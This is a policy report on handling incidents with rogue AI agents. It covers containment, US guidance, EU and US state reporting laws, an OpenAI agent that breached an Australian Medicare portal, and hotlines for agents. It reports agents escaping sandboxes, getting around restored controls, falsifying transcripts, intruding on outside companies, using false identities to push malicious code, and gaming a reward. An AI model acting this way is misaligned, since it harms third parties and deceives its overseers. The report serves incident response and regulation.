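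Incident responders traditionally isolate the infected machine. That often works for malicious software that has to run there, but an agent may do most of its work on other systems. For example, an agent on a company server might have access to email, cloud storage and a supplier's ordering system. If it has already scheduled a job in the cloud and asked a second agent to place orders, disconnecting the server won't stop the job or the second agent.

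NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for AI. According to ExecutiveGov, participants thought that isolating one host might not be enough to contain a failure, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. This was one of the report's main findings, and participants wanted more work on containment by authorisation, which means withdrawing an agent's permissions everywhere they apply. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity makes the same argument in the workshop programme, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026).

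In the example, the company would suspend the agent's identity, and the email service, cloud provider and supplier would all refuse its requests. They can do this only if they recognise the identity and learn quickly that it is suspended. A single company can arrange that internally, but an open network has no trusted issuer of agent identifiers to tell everyone about the suspension.

Participants at the workshop pointed out that outside suppliers, such as model providers, cloud companies and resellers, may hold both the technical records and the means of fixing a problem. They recommended contracts that guarantee notification, access to evidence and audit rights. A customer without such terms may have to negotiate for help during an emergency.

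### Isolating one organisation

When responders can't identify every affected agent, they can cut off the whole organisation that runs them. A marketplace can suspend its membership, and partners can reject all its traffic. In an open network each partner decides for itself whether to disconnect, so if 20 of a company's 30 partners do, its agents can still reach the other ten.

Isolating an organisation also disrupts its healthy agents and its customers. It may cut the organisation off from the people trying to help it, so responders need another way to reach each other, such as a list of phone numbers. The disruption is greater when many others depend on the organisation. Many companies download models and software from Hugging Face, so blocking it would have stopped their work without protecting them from anything harmful they had already downloaded.

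### The US guidance of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on such incidents on 16 October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* contains ten practices in five stages. The examples in the last column come partly from a summary in the National Law Review.

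| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to stop them fast; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors | Plant tripwires for escaped agents; keep logs out of agents' reach; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigation and shutdown | Preserve models and logs; stop affected agents automatically; pause similar ones; revoke credentials |
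| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Rebuild from clean copies; test every safeguard |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Warn victims, including those whose systems agents only passed through |

The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and misconfigurations. They also recommend that investigators check their findings with a model from a different family than the one they are investigating. This could have helped METR's investigators at OpenAI, who relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

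Practice 7 sets the conditions for a restart. Operators should:

- rebuild the model, its surrounding software and its tool settings from verified copies;
- patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited;
- confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work;
- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did;
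- record who decided to restart and what risk they accepted.

Under practice 2, senior leaders must also be satisfied with the risk. For incidents during training, the agencies add that the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect next time. For instance, if a developer penalises only the misbehaviour it can see, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour.

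In OpenAI's July restart, a replay would have tested whether the rebuilt package server had closed the agents' old route to the internet. It might not have revealed how the agents would get around the new controls about a day later, because agents can behave differently each time. Operators therefore also need people, or other agents in a safe environment, to attack the rebuilt system before it goes back into use.

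### Criticism of the guidance

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some force in court and in contracts. That may influence large developers, which have lawyers and customers to worry about, but it gives a victim little help during an incident.

A second complaint is that the agencies wrote their guidance mainly for developers. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that the organisations hit in recent incidents were not training or testing the agents at the time. It estimates that about half of some 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party. Under the guidance, developers should warn those parties and accept reports from them. But they should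 revoke only the credentials under their own control, so victims must find and cancel the rest themselves.

The Mitiga co-founder wants victims to monitor logs of the accounts and tokens that agents use, because the victim's own systems produce those logs and the agent can't write them. Victims also need to keep the logs for long enough. Companies typically keep them for 90 days, but Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini agents had breached three companies in May. Mitiga is a security vendor with a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the risk of deleting logs before a breach is confirmed is still real.

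The guidance also doesn't count actions caused by prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agencies treat them as instructed by an attacker. The poisoned tool from the hypothetical case would therefore fall outside the definition, even though dozens of organisations would need to contain it.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since an attack has a culprit and a point of entry, and ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers many of the steps. NIST is considering a two-part update to that guidance, one part on attacks and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, though MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. But responders often can't tell an attack from a malfunction at first. Some of OpenAI's agents may have treated other agents' messages as instructions, which is hard to classify as either. It would be safer to contain a failure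 first and classify it later, and most of the technical controls in the guidance work for both attacks and malfunctions.

### Reversibility and the banks

Because early decisions rest on poor information, it helps if people can undo them. In May 2026 CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which advises organisations to favour reversibility over efficiency. One of its main recommendations is not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems (CISA, 2026).

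For the purchasing agent, reversibility might mean placing orders that the company can cancel free of charge for 24 hours. The company might pay slightly more or wait longer for its servers, but it could stop the agent without first working out which orders were genuine. Responders can make their own measures reversible too. Suspending an account is better than deleting it, and pausing an agent with its memory intact also preserves evidence. But nobody can take back a leaked password or a secret that another company has already read.

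US banks have begun taking similar precautions with their own agents. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 November based on unnamed sources, says that several large and mid-sized banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's models had escaped. Banks are now limiting how long agents can run and how much work they can do, separating them from critical systems, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach.

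They are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had started. One source said banks were testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt them. This addresses the problem Saul describes, because if people or simpler software can take over for a day, the bank can stop a suspicious agent without first proving it's dangerous.

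None of the banks had suffered an incident of this kind, so it's too early to say how well the measures work. The measures mainly protect the banks from their own agents. For outside agents, banks rely on keeping them out. They had already been blocking them from customers' accounts, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his company would not let in "just any outside agent".

### The developers' pauses

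After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Disclosed (2026) | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
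| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |

The details of the August pauses come from Axios, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

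In every case the developer decided what to stop and for how long. Each company could act without negotiating and knew its own systems best, but it also judged its own readiness to restart while every week of delay was costing it money.

The August pauses came too late to contain the attack, which Hugging Face had ended more than a month before OpenAI announced them. Their purpose was to prevent another attack, and they correspond to the recovery stage in the US guidance. The incident of 20 September happened after OpenAI had resumed its largest run, which suggests that the strengthened controls still had gaps. OpenAI stopped the affected run this time, a clear improvement on June, when staff let a test continue after an alert.

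A developer's pause also doesn't stop agents that customers are running on models the developer has already released, or revoke credentials that its own agents have leaked. And a developer can only pause the right thing if it has noticed what is going wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects more broadly that developers locked things down quickly, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

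### Automatic halts

If people are too slow to order a halt, software could do it, as it has long done on stock exchanges. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US regulators' joint report, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Many individual shares had no equivalent safeguard, and some briefly traded for a cent. The market-wide halt did not trigger because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

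Regulators responded within weeks by introducing a five-minute trading pause for shares in large companies whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing it with Limit Up–Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on every US exchange. Regulators also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide pause to a 7% fall in the broader S&P 500 index.

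The enforced pauses that Hammond and colleagues propose for agents and the circuit breakers in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* follow the same principle. A halt works particularly well against feedback among agents, because it interrupts the loop and gives people time to investigate. It is less effective against an instruction stored in files, which will still be there when the agents resume.

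False alarms are a serious obstacle. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agent sessions are harmful, and a detector catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms, or ten for each harmful session, even though it classifies 99% of sessions correctly.

*Beyond the Prompt*, from the software company Snowflake, reports an even higher proportion from a test of a detector on the company's internal data. Of 610 flagged sessions reviewed, 561 were authorised work, 21 were confirmed detections, and the rest were unresolved. Had each flag triggered a halt, Snowflake would have interrupted about 27 legitimate sessions for every confirmed case. Halting on every flag would be worthwhile only if stopping a confirmed case prevented, on average, at least 27 times the harm caused by interrupting a legitimate session. The figures come from one vendor, and the detector looks for people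 misusing agents, so the ratio for other failures could be quite different. A short pause with the agent's work saved would make each false alarm less disruptive than a shutdown would, so a more sensitive trigger would be practical.

Even stock exchanges, with decades of data, struggle to set the right triggers for automatic halts. On 24 August 2015, the Limit Up–Limit Down system paused trading nearly 1,300 times. In a network of AI agents, an attacker could also learn what triggers a halt and set it off deliberately.

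Agent networks also have no central exchange. US stock exchanges share price data and follow the same rules, so a trading pause in one stock applies on all of them. An open agent network has no common measure like a price, no complete list of participants and nobody who can halt them all. If one marketplace stops, agents can continue their deals by email or on another platform, and rival marketplaces may gain customers by staying open.

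Halts are more practical where agents depend on a central service. A marketplace could suspend deals when orders rise abnormally fast, and Moltbook could have slowed thousands of agents by editing the file they fetched every half hour. Operators of popular tool servers could also agree on a shared signal for a temporary halt and test it together, although they would first need to settle who may send it and who pays if it was a false alarm.

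## Reporting an incident: what the law requires and what companies did

Victims can't cancel stolen credentials or fix security holes they don't know about. In several incidents in 2026, only the developer of the agents knew what had happened, sometimes for weeks, before it told the victim. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents to the authorities. Most of the known incidents of 2026 probably fall outside those laws, because legislators wrote them mainly to address deaths, injuries and major damage.

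### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must keep a record of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

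Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some that help run critical infrastructure. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread breach of laws that protect individuals. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

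Providers must also inform the authorities before they alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause. A similar rule might have helped METR, which could not run the deactivated research model from the Hugging Face attack. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that if an operator finds a serious incident and the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the operator.

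It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally apply already. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

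No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The states have acted first, with laws for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Time limit | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
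| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Perhaps formally, but probably without practical effect |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to state authorities, normally the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
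| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to state authorities | 72 hours | No, starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | 72 hours | No, starts at the beginning of 2027 |

### What counts as an incident

Both EU duties depend on the term "serious incident". The definition, as Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* sets it out, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

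- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that breaks into a company, copies its source code and leaves may cause none of these harms. For this reason, Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, which has since opened an inquiry. The Commission has said in its guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding, so a developer could still argue that the wording of the Act doesn't require it to report such an attack.

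California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly still. The term covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute reserves for single incidents on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer must report an incident that caused no harm only if a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

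The last part of California's definition comes closest to covering the Hugging Face attack, in which agents got around OpenAI's controls and falsified some of their own transcripts. But a developer could easily argue that a few small and obvious falsifications don't increase the risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

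### The Medicare portal

These laws would have changed little in one Australian case. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal. Services Australia runs both the portal and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

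OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or stolen credentials.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

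| Date (Australian time, 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
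| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach, as does the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI's notification email arrived 83 days after the breach by the Australian date, or 84 by the US date. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

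OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days, then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the Australian government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period, because it normally starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident. Even with a 72-hour limit, Services Australia could have waited 57 days if OpenAI had discovered the breach no sooner. To shorten the first period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents or search their records regularly.

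The government also handled the incident slowly. It confirmed the weakness four days after reading the email and informed the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. Officials rated the impact as low, which was reasonable given what they knew, but the breach was the first of its kind in Australia and raised questions that the agency's security team could not settle alone.

### Whether any law would have required a report

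Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have required a report, because the agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market. The article also directs reports to the member state where the incident occurred, and this incident occurred outside the EU. Even if a similar agent had got into a health statistics portal in Belgium, the article would not have applied, because an internal research agent is not a product placed on the market.

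Article 55 of the EU AI Act might have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI does this, and Article 55 doesn't specify where an incident has to happen. But the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument would be much weaker if the agent ran on a released model with the safeguards turned off.

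The exclusion also conflicts with the European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret the Act. The recital calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Development normally comes before release, so this suggests that developers should report at least some incidents that occur during training and testing. The conflict matters because most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during these stages.

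The breach also did too little harm to count as a serious incident, except on the Commission's non-binding reading. Nobody was hurt, the portal was offline only as a precaution, and a test file hardly counts as serious damage to property. On the Commission's reading, OpenAI would have struggled to defend the 29 days as "without undue delay".

The breach doesn't meet California's definition either. It caused no injury or catastrophe, and although the agent got around an Australian agency's controls, no one has said that it deceived OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force, and their definitions are so similar to California's that the same breach in 2027 would probably not be reportable there. If the breach had been a critical safety incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 15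 August.

Even a timely report might not have reached Services Australia, because under the EU and Californian laws developers report to their regulators, not to the victim. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento would have had to pass the warning on to Canberra. That would have taken time, and the weakness was still open.

Australia had no reporting law that clearly applied. An internal briefing for the responsible minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. Government sources told the broadcaster ABC that OpenAI probably hadn't broken Australian law, though a taskforce was checking this and looking for gaps in the reporting rules. The government plans to pass an AI safety law in early 2027.

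### Why the definitions fit agent networks badly

The Medicare breach was a simple case, with one agent, one developer and one victim. The definitions work even less well when a failure spreads. Suppose the poisoned tool from the hypothetical case leads agents at 60 companies to send out internal documents. No single leak may be serious enough to report, even though the combined losses are large. Each developer may see only that some customers' agents forwarded some text. The operator of the tool server sees more, but it probably has no duty to report under either article, because it neither develops a model nor sells a high-risk system.

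*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) traces part of the problem to the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73, published in September 2025. The draft assumes that an incident is a single event caused by one system. The paper gives the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. It also mentions an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its operation into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to Claude one at a time. Under the draft, that attack would not clearly be reportable, because the harm came from many small tasks.

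The Act is broader than the draft. It covers incidents that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, so a company whose agent only passed on a harmful instruction could still have a duty to report. But the time limits also depend on the provider connecting the harm to its own system. In a price loop like the one described earlier, every agent works as intended, and each provider could honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

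Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose three changes:

1. The guidelines should recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between systems as well as from one system alone.
2. Reportable harm should include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harm from repeated events.
3. Users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers should have confidential ways to report.

The first change is easy to justify and fits the wording of the Act. It would need a rule about who reports, or every company involved might leave reporting to the others. Each provider could report what its own agents did, even if it doesn't know the overall cause, and the authority could combine the reports.

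The second change is harder because guidelines can explain the outcomes listed in the Act but can't add new ones, so some of it would require amending the Act. It's also difficult to say where cumulative harm ends. The article gives the example of a Russian network that planted propaganda, which several AI models then repeated. That is a real problem, but if every repetition of a false claim counted towards an incident, almost any popular chatbot would have something to report every day. A narrower rule could cover repeated events that share an attacker, credential or instruction, which would include the poisoned tool and exclude most ordinary errors.

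The third change would help most with detection, since people outside the developer often notice a failure first, as Hugging Face did in July. However, the draft guidelines explicitly exclude incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). All three changes would therefore leave Article 55, the article most relevant to the laboratories' incidents, as it is.

### Google's intrusions and the Indian cases

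The earliest known intrusions by Google's agents date from May 2026, when Gemini got into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The Mitiga co-founder puts the delay at about four months, probably counting from the intrusions, while Fischer and Presta probably count from when Google found out.

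In India, the victims depended entirely on the developers to report the incidents. CERT-In, the government's cyber incident team, issued an advisory on 15 October 2026 after several developers told it that their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had used exposed credentials to read business records, "including personal data and confidential material" (advisory quoted in Aryan, 2026, *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation*). Agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed credential.

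None of the organisations had noticed the access. The developers found it in their own reviews and reported it voluntarily. CERT-In did not name the developers, the models or the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether the cases overlap with incidents already known.

India has one of the strictest reporting deadlines, but it did not help in this case. The victim organisation must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, so an organisation that never notices has no duty to report. In The New Indian Express, the researchers B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi propose extending the duty to any developer whose model reaches an outside system in India, whether in testing or in ordinary use.

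Their proposal avoids the biggest weakness of the EU and US definitions because it depends on what the agent did, not on how much harm followed. A developer can usually establish from its own records whether an agent entered someone else's system, long before anyone knows how much damage it did. The proposal would have covered the Medicare breach if it had happened in India. It would need to exclude ordinary visits to public websites, perhaps by covering only access that the system's owner had not authorised.

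CERT-In already recommends something similar. It asks developers to notify it and the affected organisation promptly if an agent interacts with a real system, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. It also advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days, twice the usual 90. With 90 days of logs, Services Australia would have had about a week after OpenAI's email before it started to lose records of the breach.

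Reporting duties for developers don't help detect criminals, who won't report themselves. CERT-In learned of the developers' agents only because the developers came forward. It also found, through its own searches, a campaign in which attackers used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian companies for money. A country that wants to detect both kinds of incident needs its own monitoring as well as a reporting law.

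### Near misses and a common record

Most reporting laws don't cover near misses, although these can reveal the same weaknesses as actual incidents, with much less harm. In one of the UK institute's tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Otherwise, everyone who installed the next version could have received the code.

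Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes a short standard record for such events that countries could share even if their AI laws differ. For the British case, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and tools | A hacking challenge, with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards off |
| Action beyond the task | Attempt to add malicious code to a real project, using false identities |
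| Evidence | The institute's records of its 122 test runs |
| Detection and containment | Staff noticed unusual data transfers; the maintainer rejected the code |
| Effect on others | No known harm |
| Changes before further tests | More network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design |

The opinion piece adds that a record should separate what an agent did from what researchers think it intended. This separation would have been useful to Anthropic, which at first relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. For failures in agent networks, the record would also need identifiers for the other agents involved and for any credentials they used. Two short records with those details might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations sooner. Publishing credentials would be dangerous, but companies can compare fingerprints, short codes that are calculated from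 the credentials but don't reveal them.

Reports cost money, and a standard that only the largest laboratories can meet would discourage small teams from looking for failures. The opinion piece suggests common templates and shared testing facilities. Overlapping laws add to the cost. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes one attempt to limit this, under which companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

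The authorities could also receive far more reports than they can read. If a rule had required a report for every transcript in which Anthropic's first scan found signs of internet access, the company would have sent 9.2 million reports, or about 2.3 million for each serious incident. A rule limited to unauthorised actions against other people's systems would have produced a handful of reports. AISI would have had to report on ten runs, and one official could read those reports in a day.

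Reports can also help attackers if they describe a weakness before anyone has fixed it. In the Medicare case, the portal stayed online for five days after OpenAI's email, so a public announcement on the day of the email would have revealed a weakness that attackers could still exploit. Officials worried about such early publicity, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

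A temporary delay in publication makes sense, but a permanent veto for the victim or the developer would let either of them hide an embarrassing failure. The opinion piece recommends confidential technical reports to regulators and affected operators, and public summaries that leave out the dangerous details. A deadline for the summary, which a regulator could extend if the weakness had not yet been fixed, would remove most of the temptation to wait. Companies can currently set their own timetable. In September, OpenAI promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve.

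### What public databases can count

Several public databases collect AI incidents, but mostly from news reports, so they are best at recording events that are already well known. The AI Incident Database includes the Medicare breach as incident 1707 in *Government of Australia*, its list of cases involving that government. The entry is a convenient starting point for a journalist or researcher, but it couldn't have warned Services Australia, because news outlets didn't cover the breach until the government had dealt with the portal.

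The OECD's monitor also records hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), concerns a warning from April. According to its AI-generated summary, there were no specific incidents. A count of entries used to measure whether AI is becoming more dangerous would therefore include warnings as well as incidents.

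The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which covers only autonomous agents, has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, ITWeb reports. OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A database could count those as 53 incidents or as one, depending on its rules, so totals from different databases aren't comparable. A common record would make it easier to group related events and to update an entry when an investigation changes the explanation.

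### Hotlines for agents

Agents might report incidents that people would notice too late. Two hotlines that launched around September 2026 accept reports from AI agents about other agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research built one, the AI Contact Hotline, for agents in sandboxes that can fetch web pages but not send data. The agent writes its report into the address of the page it requests. The other, the AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access. People can also use both hotlines, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*.

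Some evidence suggests that agents would report each other. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 hard mathematical problems and were told to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. One found a way to submit answers without solving the problems, and many others copied it. Then an agent publicly reported the cheating, and a growing number of agents joined in opposing it.

During the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, no agent reported anything. METR and Greenblatt found only five or six that seemed to have considered doing so. These agents had no hotline, but one may not have made a difference because they were working together on the attack. The DeepMind agents had been told they could lose their reward for breaking the rules, and they could report the cheating immediately.

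The hotlines have had very little use so far. Agents had filed three reports, two of them about Hugging Face, according to *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* in the Austrian tabloid Heute. The hotlines opened well after the Hugging Face attack, so the reports can't have helped stop it.

Reports from agents can also be wrong. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* points out that a person has to check each report, because an agent may misunderstand what it sees, or an attacker may use prompt injection to make it accuse a competitor's agents. An attacker with many agents could also send thousands of false reports to hide a real one.

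The hotline for sandboxed agents has a further drawback, because a sandbox that lets an agent send a report in a web address also lets it send a stolen password the same way. CERT-In recommends blocking every connection that a test doesn't need, which would block the hotline too. Operators could avoid this conflict with an internal hotline that forwards reports to their own security staff, but this works only if the staff act on the reports, which OpenAI's staff failed to do after the alert in June.

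## Deciding which institution must act

An incident report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In the hypothetical case of the poisoned tool, each victim can act only on its own systems. Several public bodies could plausibly take charge of the wider response, but none has all the powers it would need.

Four questions help to compare the candidates:

1. Does the body have a mandate over AI agents, or only over something related, such as banks or consumer sales?
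2. Can it see the network, by obtaining records from many operators and developers?
3. Can it compel a company to hand over records, stop an agent or repair a fault?
4. Does its power reach across borders?

### American agencies with partial powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models with their developers' consent. It has technical expertise but can't give orders. CISA can issue binding orders, but only to federal civilian agencies. In the poisoned tool scenario, CISA could order one of those agencies to disconnect from the tool server but could only advise a hospital or bank to do so.

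The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to answer its questions. In late September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are court-enforceable orders to provide evidence. The demands asked for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on an Axios report with a single unnamed source.

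The FTC's consumer protection mandate doesn't fit these incidents well. To win a case, the FTC would normally have to show that a company misled consumers or caused them substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid. A test agent that breaks into another company's servers doesn't obviously do either. The FTC might have a better case if a developer told customers that its test environments were secure when it knew they weren't. FTC investigations can establish what went wrong, but they take months, which is too slow to stop an attack.

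State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, as well as new state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have extra leverage over OpenAI because they agreed to its 2025 restructuring on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. States can act while Congress debates, but 50 offices could ask for the same transcripts and reach different conclusions. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

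Congress can subpoena witnesses and create powers that no agency has yet. But it is too slow to manage an incident itself.

### Testers, response teams, supervisors and platforms

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute has skilled staff and early access to models. But developers must agree to that access, and testing a model before release doesn't reveal what customers' agents do with it afterwards.

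National cyber response teams come closer to what an emergency requires. They take reports from victims, warn others and exchange technical details with similar teams abroad. They handle incidents whatever the cause, so they don't have to decide first whether an attacker hijacked an agent or the agent overstepped on its own. CERT-In, the Indian team, has the legal power to demand information and give directions to companies. Many other teams can only advise. All the teams, including CERT-In, depend heavily on someone noticing the problem.

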